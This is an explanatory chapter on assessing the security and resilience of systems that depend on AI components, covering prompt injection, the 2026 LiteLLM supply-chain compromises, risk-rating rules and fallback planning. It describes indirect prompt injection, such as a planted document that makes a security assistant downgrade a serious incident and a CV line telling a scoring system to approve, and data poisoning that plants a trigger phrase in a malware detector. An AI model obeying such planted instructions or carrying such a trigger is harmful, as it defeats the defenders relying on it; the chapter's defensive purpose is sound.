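# Security assessment and assurance for systems that depend on AI components

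## What is assessed, and how AI components change the task

Security assessment means finding out how well a system meets its security objectives. Organisations have assessed networks, servers and ordinary programs for decades, and they now also have to assess services in which a learned model decides, recommends or acts. A learned model is software that gets its behaviour from training data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Such services are already common. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) cites a November 2024 survey in which about three quarters of UK financial firms were using AI, and most of the uses involved some degree of automated decision-making.

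An assessment should cover the whole service. A payment system can fail even when its model has excellent test scores, or work well with a mediocre model because people check the output.

### One service and its parts

*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) gives the example of an AI assistant for analysts in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's networks for signs of attack. The assistant is built on a large language model, which is trained to produce text by predicting it piece by piece. It summarises alerts, looks up reports about known attackers, recommends a severity level and starts prepared responses.

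The model is only one part of the system. The system also includes prompts, the standing text in which the organisation describes the assistant's job. Other software retrieves data, such as alerts, tickets, threat reports and web pages, and adds it to the prompt. The assistant can call tools, which are programs that can, for example, close a ticket or cut a laptop off from the network, and each tool runs under a set of permissions. Hosting usually includes cloud servers, network links, stored credentials and logs, and often an outside provider who runs the model. Finally, analysts receive the assistant's recommendations and may check them carefully or approve them with little scrutiny.

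An AI component is a model together with its prompts, data and tools. The security operations centre is an AI-dependent system if its service changes or stops when that component is wrong, manipulated or absent. A model that only produces a monthly chart for managers would not make the centre AI-dependent.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe an attack in which the attacker plants instructions in a document that the assistant later retrieves. The assistant then marks a serious incident as minor, and no analyst looks at it. The centre fails at its job even though nobody has stolen a password or broken into a server, and every machine is in the state its administrators intended.

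### Tests, assessments, audits, certificates and assurance

People in the field use these terms loosely, so a buyer who asks for one may get another. The table separates them by the question each one addresses and the evidence it uses.

| Activity | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Does the system behave as expected under stated conditions? | A record of inputs, conditions and observed behaviour |
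| Security assessment | How well does the system meet its security objectives? | Test results, plus what assessors learn from settings, documents, logs and staff |
| Audit | Does the system, or its operator, meet stated criteria? | An auditor's finding against each criterion |
| Certification | Did a named thing meet a published standard? | A certificate with a scope and a date |
| Assurance | Is there good reason to believe a stated claim about the system? | All of the above, with an argument that ties it to the claim |

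The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the standard account of assessment. It divides the methods into testing, examination and interviewing, and recommends combining techniques because none gives a full picture alone. For example, a tester can feed the security assistant doctored alerts and watch what it does. If it never deletes logs during the test, the tester has to examine its permission settings to find out that it could. The tester also has to interview the night shift to find out that nobody reads the summaries after midnight.

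A certificate may cover something other than the system, so certification needs the most careful reading. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, certifies an organisation's management arrangements. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) discusses certificates for assurance professionals and for the processes that assurance firms use, but excludes certificates for AI products from its scope. It also calls certification a static process, which is a drawback while best practice is still changing. Audits have their own levels of confidence, and an independent audit requires an auditor who is not responsible for the system.

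The vocabulary is unsettled. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts, lists harmonised terminology among the foundations the field still needs. When NIST published its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* in August 2026, it first asked for public comments on what "testing", "evaluation", "validation" and "verification" mean for AI.

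### Threat models, confidentiality, integrity and availability

Nobody can test whether a system is secure against everything, so assessors start from a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they can reach, what they know and what they want. For the security assistant, one threat model might cover an outsider who can email staff but has no account, and another a contractor who can edit tickets. The planted document is a realistic attack for either of them only if the assistant reads the emails or tickets they can write.

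The threat model also specifies the adversary and the harm for a penetration test, an authorised, simulated attack that shows whether that adversary can cause that harm. A red team does similar work with a broader scope, imitating a particular kind of adversary to help the defenders improve.

Security practitioners traditionally sort harms under confidentiality (only authorised people can read the information), integrity (nobody can alter information or systems without authority) and availability (people can use both when they need them). Attacks on learned models fit these headings reasonably well. Allahbakhsh and colleagues repeat a mapping from Rosenberg and others in which copying a model by querying it, or working out what was in its training data, harms confidentiality. Disguising an input so that the model misreads it, or poisoning the training data, harms integrity. Flooding the model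 with expensive requests harms availability. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, agree that the headings still apply but add that attackers have more to steal, including the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

The downgraded incident is harder to classify. An assessor can call it an integrity failure because a decision went wrong, but nobody changed a file without authority, so a tool that looks for unauthorised changes will find none. The attacker undermined the centre's purpose, which is to triage incidents accurately.

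### Four properties that upset ordinary assessment

A language model's outputs vary between runs because the model computes how likely each possible continuation is, and the software around it usually picks among the likely ones with some randomness. The same alert can be rated "high" on one run and "medium" on the next. An attack may also depend on the exact wording of a prompt, the order of the retrieved documents or what the assistant has stored in memory. A tester who gains administrator access to a conventional system can write down the steps and expect the client to be able to repeat them. With an AI component, the same steps may work on some runs and fail on others, so the tester needs to report a success rate and the conditions under which it was measured. A single output proves little, whether it is alarming or reassuring. Incident investigators may also be unable to reproduce the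 failure they are investigating.

Language models can treat data as instructions. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent protection, because they receive instructions and data as one run of text and predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. In his example, a candidate hides a line of text in a CV that tells a recruiter's scoring system to approve the application. This is indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content that a language model later reads and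 may follow. Security assistants are particularly exposed because much of what they read, such as the text of phishing emails, comes from attackers.

Experts disagree about how far this can be fixed. David C thinks there may never be a complete cure and calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with privileges that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf. Allahbakhsh and colleagues are a little more hopeful. They point to research that trains models to rank trusted instructions above other text, or that separates the two structurally. They describe the separation as fragile and hard to validate across several steps of work, but not impossible. An assessor can proceed in the same way on either view. David C advises assuming the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool the model can call, and looking for safeguards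 outside the model that limit the damage. (A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects or limits harm. Security standards call it a "control".) He also passes on a design rule that while a model processes text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party.

Many organisations rent their models through an interface and cannot see inside them. Shelby notes that the provider may change the model without notice, which makes deterioration much harder to detect than in a model the firm hosts itself. Ordinary software suppliers push updates too, but an administrator can usually see a version number and hold the update back for testing. If assessors test the security assistant in March and the provider replaces its model in April, the test results may no longer apply, even though the prompts, tools and permissions are unchanged.

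Monitoring systems mostly check whether a service responds and how fast, so they can miss an AI component that is running but giving wrong answers. Shelby describes a credit-scoring model at a firm that gradually moves into a new group of customers. The model scores every application on time and passes every availability check, but its scores fit the new customers less and less. This is called silent degradation. Engineers of large distributed systems know a similar problem as grey failure, where a part is neither fully working nor fully broken, and Shelby thinks AI makes it the normal case. To catch silent degradation, a firm has to monitor the model's inputs and the accuracy of its answers, and decide beforehand how much error counts as failure.

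These properties make one another worse. For example, if a provider's update causes the security assistant to miss serious incidents slightly more often, the extra misses will at first look like ordinary variation between runs.

### Whether the model is trustworthy, and whether the service survives

Most rules written for AI concern trustworthiness. The EU's AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework differ in legal force, but all address whether an AI system is accurate, fair, documented and properly overseen. Shelby contrasts them with rules on operational resilience, chiefly the UK financial regulators' regime and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which are based on the assumption that systems fail. A UK bank has to identify its important services, set an impact tolerance for each (the greatest disruption it has declared acceptable) and show that it can stay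 within that limit.

The trustworthiness rules treat an outside model provider as a source of documents and conformity statements, while the resilience rules treat it as a service the bank could lose at any time.

A model can therefore pass the first kind of examination and still leave the service badly exposed. Suppose the security assistant is accurate, well documented and supervised, but its provider has an outage during an attack. If the centre has cut its staff to match the assistant's productivity, or if the remaining analysts are out of practice at sorting alerts by hand, the centre stops working. No measurement of the model would have revealed this weakness. Conversely, an error-prone model may be tolerable where competent people check each recommendation and can carry on without it.

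Shelby argues that firms tend to miss the gap because different departments are responsible for the two subjects and rarely share a register. This is plausible, but it is his observation, and he gives no survey figures. His credit-scoring case also shows that resilience rules can miss problems, since a tolerance that counts only hours of outage would record no breach. An assessor needs both examinations, but the resilience rules are more pressing for a financial firm because they already apply, while the EU has postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

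### An old discipline or a new one

In 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) took the position that assessing AI components does not require a new discipline, despite their awkward properties. *AI Red Teaming*, by CISA officials Spring and Bawa, treats AI red teaming as part of the testing and evaluation of AI, and that in turn as part of the testing and evaluation of software, which has existed for more than four decades.

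They disputed three supposed differences between AI and other software. Safety risks in software are not new. In the 1980s, a flaw in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. The flaw was a race condition, an error in the order of operations that appears unpredictably and is hard to reproduce. Software also already needed testing for reliability in unfamiliar conditions, since automated braking software has to cope with slick roads and unexpected pedestrians. Finally, they argued that software in general is unpredictable. Changing one or a few bytes of the network input to the web server NGINX could give an attacker control of the whole machine. They conceded that AI needs "some adaptation", but nothing drastic.

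The first two arguments are convincing, but the third is weaker. Part of it rests on Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can decide in advance how any given program will behave. This limits what can be proved, and it applies equally to programs with no randomness. The NGINX case also differs from prompt injection in the way that matters most to a defender, because the maintainers could find and correct the faulty code.

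Allahbakhsh and colleagues argue for new success criteria but keep nearly all of the older discipline, including explicit threat models, evidence that an attack works, and advice on repair. They object that conventional penetration tests usually measure success by access gained, data exposed or machines controlled, and so cannot score the downgraded incident. They would count it as a penetration if a feasible attack makes the AI component defeat the system's purpose. This is closer to CISA's position than it first appears, because software testers have long had to check whether a product is fit for its purpose, and the proposal brings that check into simulated attacks. CISA is right about the process, but the process needs a different definition of a finding, as Allahbakhsh and colleagues argue.

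Sinha and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, take a view between the two positions. Their work draws on a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on conventional red teaming, which gives some evidence of what happens when the disciplines stay apart. None of the conventional papers reported an attack on an AI component. None of the AI papers reported agreeing terms with the client beforehand, scanning the system or exploiting its ordinary software. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what commercial teams do, but the pattern suggests that a client who hires only one sort of team will get an incomplete assessment. Some specialists want separate institutions for AI flaws, with their own disclosure centres and bug bounties, because they fear that following cybersecurity practice would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues answer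 that attackers take the easiest way in, whether through an AI component or a conventional one. They accept that many AI weaknesses have no known fix, but note that this is also true of a few conventional ones, such as the Spectre flaws in processors. They advise reporting an unfixable weakness as a class, listing each instance separately, and putting layers of protection around the model.

Official guidance has since stressed both the similarities and the differences between AI and other software. NIST describes managing the risks of AI with methods similar to those for any software, and is adapting its general catalogue of safeguards accordingly. The concept paper for that project, quoted in Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025), also calls the risks of AI "distinct from traditional software". In October 2026 NIST retitled the project *SP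 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, because an executive order now requires US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for "Artificial Intelligence". The new term also applies to ordinary predictive models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) accepts CISA's scheme and recommends that testers also examine how people's behaviour shifts over months of using a system, which automated tests of single exchanges cannot capture.

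CISA has become more guarded about agents, AI systems that plan and carry out actions with tools. In May 2026, CISA and five partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on adopting them. Any security auditor would recognise several of the risk areas that TechInformed lists from the guidance, such as excessive privileges, poor configuration and unclear accountability. But in a passage quoted by TinyFish, the agencies also tell organisations to "assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly" until evaluation methods mature, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

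## Finding the AI components and checking where they came from

An assessor can only test components they know about, so the assessment starts with an inventory. AI components enter an organisation in four ways, and each leaves different traces.

The organisation's own engineers build some AI components, which the assessor can find by searching code repositories for machine-learning libraries, model files and training scripts, and by checking the bills for the processors that run models. Other components come inside purchased products. A routine update may add a language model to a ticketing system, for example, so the assessor has to read release notes and ask suppliers which features use a model and whether a customer can switch them off.

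Some software calls an outside provider's model over the internet. Invoices, network traffic to the provider and stored API keys (the passwords that programs use) reveal these calls. Staff also adopt AI tools without approval, for example when an analyst pastes alerts into a personal chatbot account. Web logs and expense claims show some of this "shadow AI", but use on a personal phone leaves no trace on the organisation's network, so the assessor has to ask staff, who will be more candid if they do not expect punishment.

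For each component, the inventory needs at least the following, shown here for the security assistant from the previous section.

| Record | Entry for the security assistant | Why the assessor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Model release, prompt version, versions of supporting libraries | To tell whether old test results still apply |
| Data sources | Training data where known, plus the alerts, tickets and web pages it reads | To see who could influence its answers |
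| Tools | Closing tickets, isolating laptops, and the permissions for each | To estimate the damage a wrong action could do |
| Credentials | Every key it holds or can reach, and where copies exist | To know what to replace after a theft |
| Owner | A named person with authority to switch it off | To get decisions made during an incident |
| Provider | The company running the model, and any software in between | To trace outages and compromises |

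If the provider will not disclose the training data or the exact model version, the inventory should list it as "unknown", because a blank looks like an oversight. The inventory should also link each component to the services that use it, as a starting point for measuring dependence.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets other software call many providers' models through one interface. An inventory that lists only models would leave it out, yet it often runs alongside the keys for every provider an organisation uses. In March 2026 attackers got in through a security tool and put malware into LiteLLM.

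The tool was Trivy, a free scanner that looks for known flaws in software. LiteLLM's maintainers ran it in their build pipeline, the automated steps that test, package and publish each release. According to Aqua Security (2026), which owns Trivy, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's own pipeline in late February and stole a privileged token. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used credentials that still worked to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags on the component that runs Trivy in GitHub pipelines. A tag is a movable label, so developers who requested a specific older version by its tag got the attackers' code.

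In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM maintainers Dholakia and Jaff (2026) name three weaknesses in LiteLLM's pipeline. All its steps shared one environment, that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing releases, and the pipeline fetched Trivy without pinning it to an exact version. The malicious scanner could therefore read the publishing credentials. This was the maintainers' best understanding at the time, and BoostSecurity cautions in *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* that the exact machine and channel remained unconfirmed.

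On 24 March the attackers uploaded two LiteLLM versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install packages. The maintainers found no malicious code in the project's main source on GitHub, so a customer who reviewed that source would have seen nothing wrong. OSV's public advisory, *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), points to a startup file in the second version. Python processes such files every time it starts, even for a program that never uses LiteLLM. The malware stole cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys administrators use to log in to servers, and it spread across clusters of machines. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) reports that it was discovered when the package crashed inside a code editor.

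Accounts differ on how long the exposure lasted. Dholakia and Jaff put it at about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures deserve more weight because PyPI runs the index. PyPI also compared the downloads with the usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute and estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installs fetched whatever version was latest.

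In August the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of the stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung and Cisco, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A domain in the archive is evidence of exposure but does not show that anyone later broke into that company.

### What each supply-chain check proves and misses

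A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what a piece of software contains. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, began with ordinary software and now have fields for models and datasets, such as a model's type, training data and licence. An organisation with up-to-date bills of materials could have searched them on 24 March for every system that contained LiteLLM 1.82.7. But a bill of materials is the supplier's own declaration. It can list a dataset without showing that someone has tampered with it, and it may leave out the tools that built the product, as a bill for LiteLLM could have left out Trivy.

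The next check is whether the files are the right ones. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes it. If the customer's hash matches the publisher's, they have the same file. A lock file applies this check to a whole application by recording the exact version and hash of every package. Customers who installed from a lock file made before 24 March kept getting a clean LiteLLM. PyPI warns that the output of `pip freeze`, a common substitute, does not count as a lock because it records versions without hashes.

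A malicious file also matches its own hash, so a customer who refreshed the lock file that morning could have pinned the malicious version. PyPI therefore suggests a cooldown, a setting that refuses packages published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have kept out the March releases. Cooldowns also delay urgent fixes, so PyPI recommends pairing them with a scanner that lets security updates through.

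A digital signature adds the publisher's identity. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. Models usually come as several files, so signing tools hash each file and sign the list of hashes. A valid signature proves that someone who controlled the signing key or account signed exactly these files.

LiteLLM's maintainers adopted signing after March. Dholakia, in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, also lists isolated environments for scans and short-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI. On 21 October attackers bypassed all these measures. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, they had the GitHub tokens of three engineers. They used one token to switch off a protection and alter the release process, another to approve the release, and the third to delete the logs. The altered process took its source code from "Berri-AI/litellm",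 a lookalike of the real "BerriAI/litellm". According to LiteLLM (2026), its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version.

The company believes the attackers found the tokens in the logs of an internal LiteLLM installation that was reachable from the internet. Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, sometimes includes a user's GitHub token in its responses, and LiteLLM can log those responses. The company later marked parts of its first-day account as inaccurate or incomplete, so it is less certain exactly how the attackers got the tokens than that the company's pipeline signed the malware. The episode is also a reason to list logs in the credentials row of the inventory.

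A customer who verified the signature in October would have had no warning. Checking provenance, the record of which source and process produced a file, could have worked better. According to Help Net Security, the container image's build record named the lookalike repository. The check has to compare that name with the expected one automatically, because few people would notice the extra hyphen.

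Signatures have the same limit for models. An attacker might plant training examples that teach a malware detector to ignore any file containing a certain phrase. If the developer signs the finished model without knowing this, the signature is still valid. To look for poisoning, an assessor has to examine where the data came from and test the model's behaviour, and may still miss a trigger that nobody thinks to try.

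A model's file format can also be a security risk. Developers have long shared models as pickle files, Python's general format for saving objects, and a pickle file can run hidden code as soon as a program loads it. Scanners flag suspicious pickle files, but attackers can disguise the code. The safetensors format avoids this problem by storing only the model's numbers and a short description. Loading weights from a safetensors file should not run code, but a script shipped in the same folder might run, and the weights themselves may be poisoned.

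Dependency scanning compares an application's packages with public lists of known flaws. A scanner can find the March versions of LiteLLM now that an advisory exists, but it could not have found them before someone reported them, and PyPI received its first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. A scanner also needs access to the software it examines, which made Trivy useful to the attackers. The inventory should therefore include the scanner, which should run at a fixed version and without access to any publishing credentials.

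### From an inventory to a risk rating

Once an assessor has gathered this evidence, someone has to decide which components are most at risk. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) proposes rating them by fixed rules, so that the same evidence always gives the same rating.

Huang and colleagues take their list of attacks from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems, with mitigations for each. The catalogue does not measure how well a particular organisation has implemented a mitigation, so they define 62 safeguards, each tied to evidence that another person can inspect, such as a lock file, a scan report or a gateway's settings. An assessor scores each safeguard from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong).

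The rules then combine the scores. Some safeguards are mandatory for a mitigation, and others can stand in for one another:

strength of mitigation = min(weakest mandatory safeguard, strongest alternative safeguard)

Each attack technique has core mitigations, which block it directly, and optional ones, which add depth. The rules turn their strengths into a feasibility level:

- 3 if any core mitigation is at 0;
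- 2 if every core mitigation is at least 1, but one is at 1 or an optional one is at 0;
- 1 if every core mitigation is at least 2, but one is at 2 or an optional one is at 1;
- 0 if every core mitigation is at 3 and every optional one is at least 2.

Suppose a core mitigation against supply-chain attacks requires pinned versions, a bill of materials and published hashes. KServe, a program for running models, scored 3 for pinning, 0 for the bill of materials and 1 for hashes. The lowest score is 0, so the attack gets the top feasibility level despite the excellent pinning. If KServe's developers add a bill of materials that scores 2, the lowest score becomes 1 and the feasibility level falls to 2, provided no other core mitigation is missing.

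The system's owner separately rates the impact of each attack from 0 to 3. Multiplying each attack's feasibility by its impact and adding up the results gives an index for the whole system.

Huang and colleagues tried the method on five open-source projects. Public repositories hold evidence for only 15 of the 62 safeguards, but those 15 were enough to rate 54 techniques. They scored missing evidence as 0 and set every impact to 2, so the worst possible index is 324. They then recalculated the index as if each project had raised up to eight safeguards to the top score.

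| Project | Index before | Index after | Techniques at feasibility 3, before | Techniques at feasibility 3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | 198 | 184 | 19 | 19 |
| vLLM | 232 | 210 | 25 | 25 |
| TorchServe | 268 | 230 | 30 | 25 |
| Ultralytics | 298 | 256 | 42 | 38 |
| cassava-example | 324 | 266 | 54 | 43 |

Every index improved, but every project still had many techniques at the top level because the improvements did not change the core mitigations those techniques depend on. Huang and colleagues also made real changes to copies of KServe and vLLM, adding automated bills of materials and code scanning. In each copy, one of the 54 techniques dropped a level.

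### Whether repeatable scores are correct

The calculation is repeatable. Huang and colleagues used a solver to check 302 statements about it, such as that strengthening a safeguard never makes an attack more feasible, and found no counterexamples. This proves that the calculation follows its rules, but it is not evidence that the rules describe real attacks.

The scores people enter into it are less repeatable. When two assessors independently scored the same two projects, they agreed exactly on 60 per cent of 30 scores and came within one level on 96.7 per cent. Huang and colleagues conclude that such differences are unlikely to dominate the results. But in 7 of the 12 disagreements, only one assessor gave a 0, and a single 0 on a mandatory safeguard can raise a technique to the top feasibility level.

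The choice of rules matters even more. When Huang and colleagues treated every safeguard as mandatory, all five projects scored 324 before and after the improvements. They present strictness as a policy decision and advise checking that a policy can still be used to distinguish projects.

Some of the ratings also look wrong. Ultralytics, an image-recognition library, scores at least as well as TorchServe on every safeguard that applies to both, yet its index is 30 points worse. The difference can only come from the five safeguards marked as not applicable to Ultralytics, such as limits on how often users may query a service. A library therefore gets a worse index for lacking protections that a running service needs.

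The framework also accepts a Trivy configuration file as evidence of vulnerability scanning, so a pipeline like LiteLLM's could have earned credit for using the tool that let the attackers in. The assessor checks version pinning in the application's own dependency files, which may not list an unpinned scanner used in a build script.

Real attacks are only a weak test of the ratings. TechRadar's *Popular Python AI library hacked to deliver malware* reported that attackers slipped a cryptocurrency miner into releases of Ultralytics in December 2024. The framework rates that project second worst of the five, but Huang and colleagues scored a version from January 2026, so the rating did not predict the attack.

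A proper check would be to attempt the rated techniques against the rated systems and compare the results. Huang and colleagues did not do this, and they do not claim to estimate how often attacks will happen. Their ratings are useful for tracking one system under an unchanged policy and for choosing what to attack first in a penetration test, but a buyer should not use them to rank suppliers.

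## Measuring dependence and testing the fallback

An inventory records which AI components an organisation has, but not what would happen to a service if one of them stopped, or kept running but gave wrong answers. An assessor has to find that out by looking at how much of the work the component does, who or what could replace it, and how long the replacement could keep going.

In July 2026 Shelby proposed a method for this, the AI Resilience Framework. He wrote it for financial firms, and he wants them to add AI to the records they already keep of important services and impact tolerances instead of building a separate register of AI risks. The framework has five steps:

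1. Map each AI component to the important services that rely on it.
2. Classify each dependency by how critical it is and how easily the firm could do without it.
3. Extend the service's impact tolerance to cover wrong answers as well as outages.
4. Give the service a fallback, a path by which it continues without the AI component, and exercise that path.
5. Add up the dependencies on each outside provider and manage the total as an exposure in its own right.

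The mapping often misses AI components because they tend to sit below the level of detail at which firms catalogue their services. The entry for a payments service might list its databases and network links but omit the fraud model inside a purchased screening product. Firms can catch such omissions by following a few real payments from start to finish and noting every point where a model decides or filters something.

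Shelby puts the work under the senior manager accountable for operational resilience, not under an AI ethics or model-risk committee. His test is whether that manager can describe the fallback for each critical AI component.

### Criticality, substitutability and the four tiers

Criticality is how much a component contributes to an important service, and so how much of the impact tolerance its failure would use up. The framework rates it as high or low. Substitutability is how easily the firm could continue the service with another model or without AI, and it has three classes. A dependency is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or provider with an acceptable amount of time and effort. It is degradable if the firm could fall back on a simpler service or one without AI, such as manual work or fixed rules, and stay within its impact tolerance. It is irreducible if there is no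 viable fallback, so losing the component means losing the service.

Two levels of criticality and three classes of substitutability make six combinations, which the framework sorts into four tiers.

| Criticality | Substitutability | Tier | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Irreducible | 1 | Assurance from the provider, exit and continuity plans, attention from the board, engineering work to make the component replaceable |
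| High | Degradable | 2 | An impact tolerance for running without the component, regular rehearsal of the fallback |
| High | Substitutable | 2 | As above |
| Low | Irreducible | 3 | Containment and monitoring, with a watch for the component spreading into critical services |
| Low | Degradable | None given | None given |
| Low | Substitutable | 4 | Standard monitoring and change control |

The tiers leave out degradable components of low criticality, such as a tool that drafts minutes of internal meetings. Staff could write the minutes themselves and little depends on the tool, so it fits naturally in Tier 4. But Shelby requires a fallback only for dependencies above Tier 4, so nobody would rehearse the manual path. That is fine for internal minutes, but not if the tool later starts recording what customers said in complaints, so the warning about tools spreading into critical services should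 apply here too.

Tier 2 combines two cases that need different tests. A firm that plans to switch to another model has to check that its prompts and tools work with that model, since wording tuned for one model may work badly with another. A firm that plans to hand the work to people has to check how many there are and whether they still know how to do it.

Whether a dependency is degradable depends on the impact tolerance, but the firm doesn't extend that tolerance to wrong answers until the next step. The first classification is therefore provisional, and the firm should revisit it once it has decided how much error it can accept.

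Shelby acknowledges that the scales are qualitative. He suggests replacing the three classes with a score for the time and effort substitution would take, so that firms could calibrate the boundaries between tiers instead of asserting them. For now, two competent assessors could put the same component in different tiers.

### Transaction monitoring and a customer assistant

Shelby applies the framework to three examples from a financial firm: a model that monitors payments, an assistant that answers customers, and an outside provider whose model several services share. The shared provider is a case of concentration, because losing it would affect all those services at once. In the payments example, the firm replaces a rules engine, which applied fixed rules such as holding any transfer above a certain sum to a new recipient, with a machine-learning model. The model is highly critical because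 it sits inside the payments service. If the firm has scrapped the rules engine and has no other way to monitor payments, the dependency is irreducible and belongs in Tier 1.

The model might drift until it lets suspicious payments through or blocks legitimate ones, and neither failure would appear as an outage. The firm therefore needs monitoring for silent degradation, assurance about the model and its provider, and a plan for continuing without it. One option is to bring back a set of rules as a fallback and keep it updated, because fraudsters change their methods and rules left unchanged for two years may catch little. If the firm does keep working rules, the dependency becomes degradable and moves to Tier 2. Examining the model's accuracy would not have prompted this decision, since the model may well be more accurate than the rules it replaced.

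The customer assistant, which uses a large language model to answer customers' first questions, is also highly critical. But the firm still has a staffed contact centre that can handle the volume, so the dependency is degradable and belongs in Tier 2. The firm should set an impact tolerance for operating without the assistant, keep enough competent staff to absorb the work, and rehearse the switch to them. The main danger is that managers see the assistant performing well and cut the contact centre below the size the fallback needs. That would move the dependency towards Tier 1, even though neither the software nor the register had changed.

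### How long the staff can cope

A constructed example shows how far such cuts can go before they matter. Customers send the firm 10,000 queries a day, evenly over 24 hours. The assistant answers 8,000, and the contact centre answers the other 2,000, which is all it has the staff for. The firm's impact tolerance is a backlog of 4,000 unanswered queries. If the assistant stops, the contact centre receives all 10,000 and still answers 2,000, so the backlog grows by 8,000 a day:

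time to reach the tolerance = tolerance ÷ (daily queries − daily capacity of the fallback)

4,000 ÷ (10,000 − 2,000) = half a day

After 12 hours the firm is outside its tolerance. With more staff it would have longer.

| Queries staff can answer per day | Time until the backlog reaches 4,000 |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 12 hours |
| 6,000 | 1 day |
| 8,000 | 2 days |
| 9,000 | 4 days |
| 10,000 | Never |

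The relation is nonlinear. A firm that cuts its capacity by about a ninth, from 9,000 to 8,000 queries, halves the time it can survive without the assistant.

The table also shows that the length of the outage matters, which the three classes leave out. With capacity for 2,000 queries, the assistant is degradable in a ten-hour outage and irreducible in a two-day one. A register entry that reads "degradable for up to 12 hours" is more useful than one that reads "degradable", because the firm can compare those 12 hours with the time it needs to put an alternative in place. If it can switch to another provider's model in three hours, the backlog peaks at 1,000 and the service stays well within its tolerance. If it first has to sign a contract and rewrite its prompts, the second provider is no help in this outage.

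Extra staff help only once they arrive. If they raise the capacity to 8,000 after six hours, the backlog will already have reached 2,000. It then grows by 2,000 a day and reaches the tolerance 30 hours after the outage began.

The real figures would probably be worse. Customers who get no answer tend to write again, and staff are slower at answering the types of question the assistant has handled for the past year. Measuring these effects requires an exercise.

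### When wrong answers count as a failure

A tolerance measured in hours doesn't catch silent degradation, so Shelby recommends that firms monitor for drift, run tests on questions with known answers, and set thresholds that trigger the fallback. The firm should notice the problem before its customers or regulators do.

Drift is a change in the data a model receives compared with the data on which its developers trained or tested it. One common measure in credit scoring is the population stability index. The firm divides applicants into groups and compares each group's share now (*p*) with its share when the model was last validated (*q*):

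index = sum over all groups of (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p* ÷ *q*)

Suppose low, middle and high earners made up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of applicants at validation, and now make up 30, 30 and 40 per cent. The low earners contribute 0.10 to the index, the middle earners nothing and the high earners 0.14, for a total of 0.24. By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a major shift. This firm is just below the upper threshold and should already be investigating.

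An index like this measures the inputs and does not directly measure the quality of the answers. A model may score the new applicants well even if the inputs have changed. It may also get worse while the inputs stay the same, for example because a provider has replaced it or because the same kinds of customer have started to default more often.

To test the output, the firm keeps a set of questions whose correct answers it has established, sends them through the live system at intervals and counts the errors. Engineers call this a canary set. The questions should pass through the same prompts, retrieval and tools as real ones, because a test of the model alone would miss a fault in the documents the system retrieves. The firm also has to update the set as its products change, or it will mark a correct answer about this year's fees as wrong.

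The less often a firm tests, the more customers a fault can reach. In the constructed example, the assistant answers 8,000 queries a day and normally gets 2 per cent wrong. If an update raises that to 7 per cent, customers receive 400 extra wrong answers a day. A firm that tests once a day may not discover the fault until all 400 have gone out. To stay within a limit of 100, it has to test every six hours and act at once on a bad result.

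It also needs a threshold that separates a fault from chance variation. With 200 questions per test, the healthy assistant gets about 4 wrong on average and the faulty one about 14. If the firm sets the threshold at 10 wrong answers, a single test detects the faulty assistant about nine times in ten. The firm would also get a false alarm about once a month if it tested four times a day. These figures assume that the questions resemble real traffic and that errors occur independently. With only 20 questions, the healthy and the faulty assistant would often get the same score.

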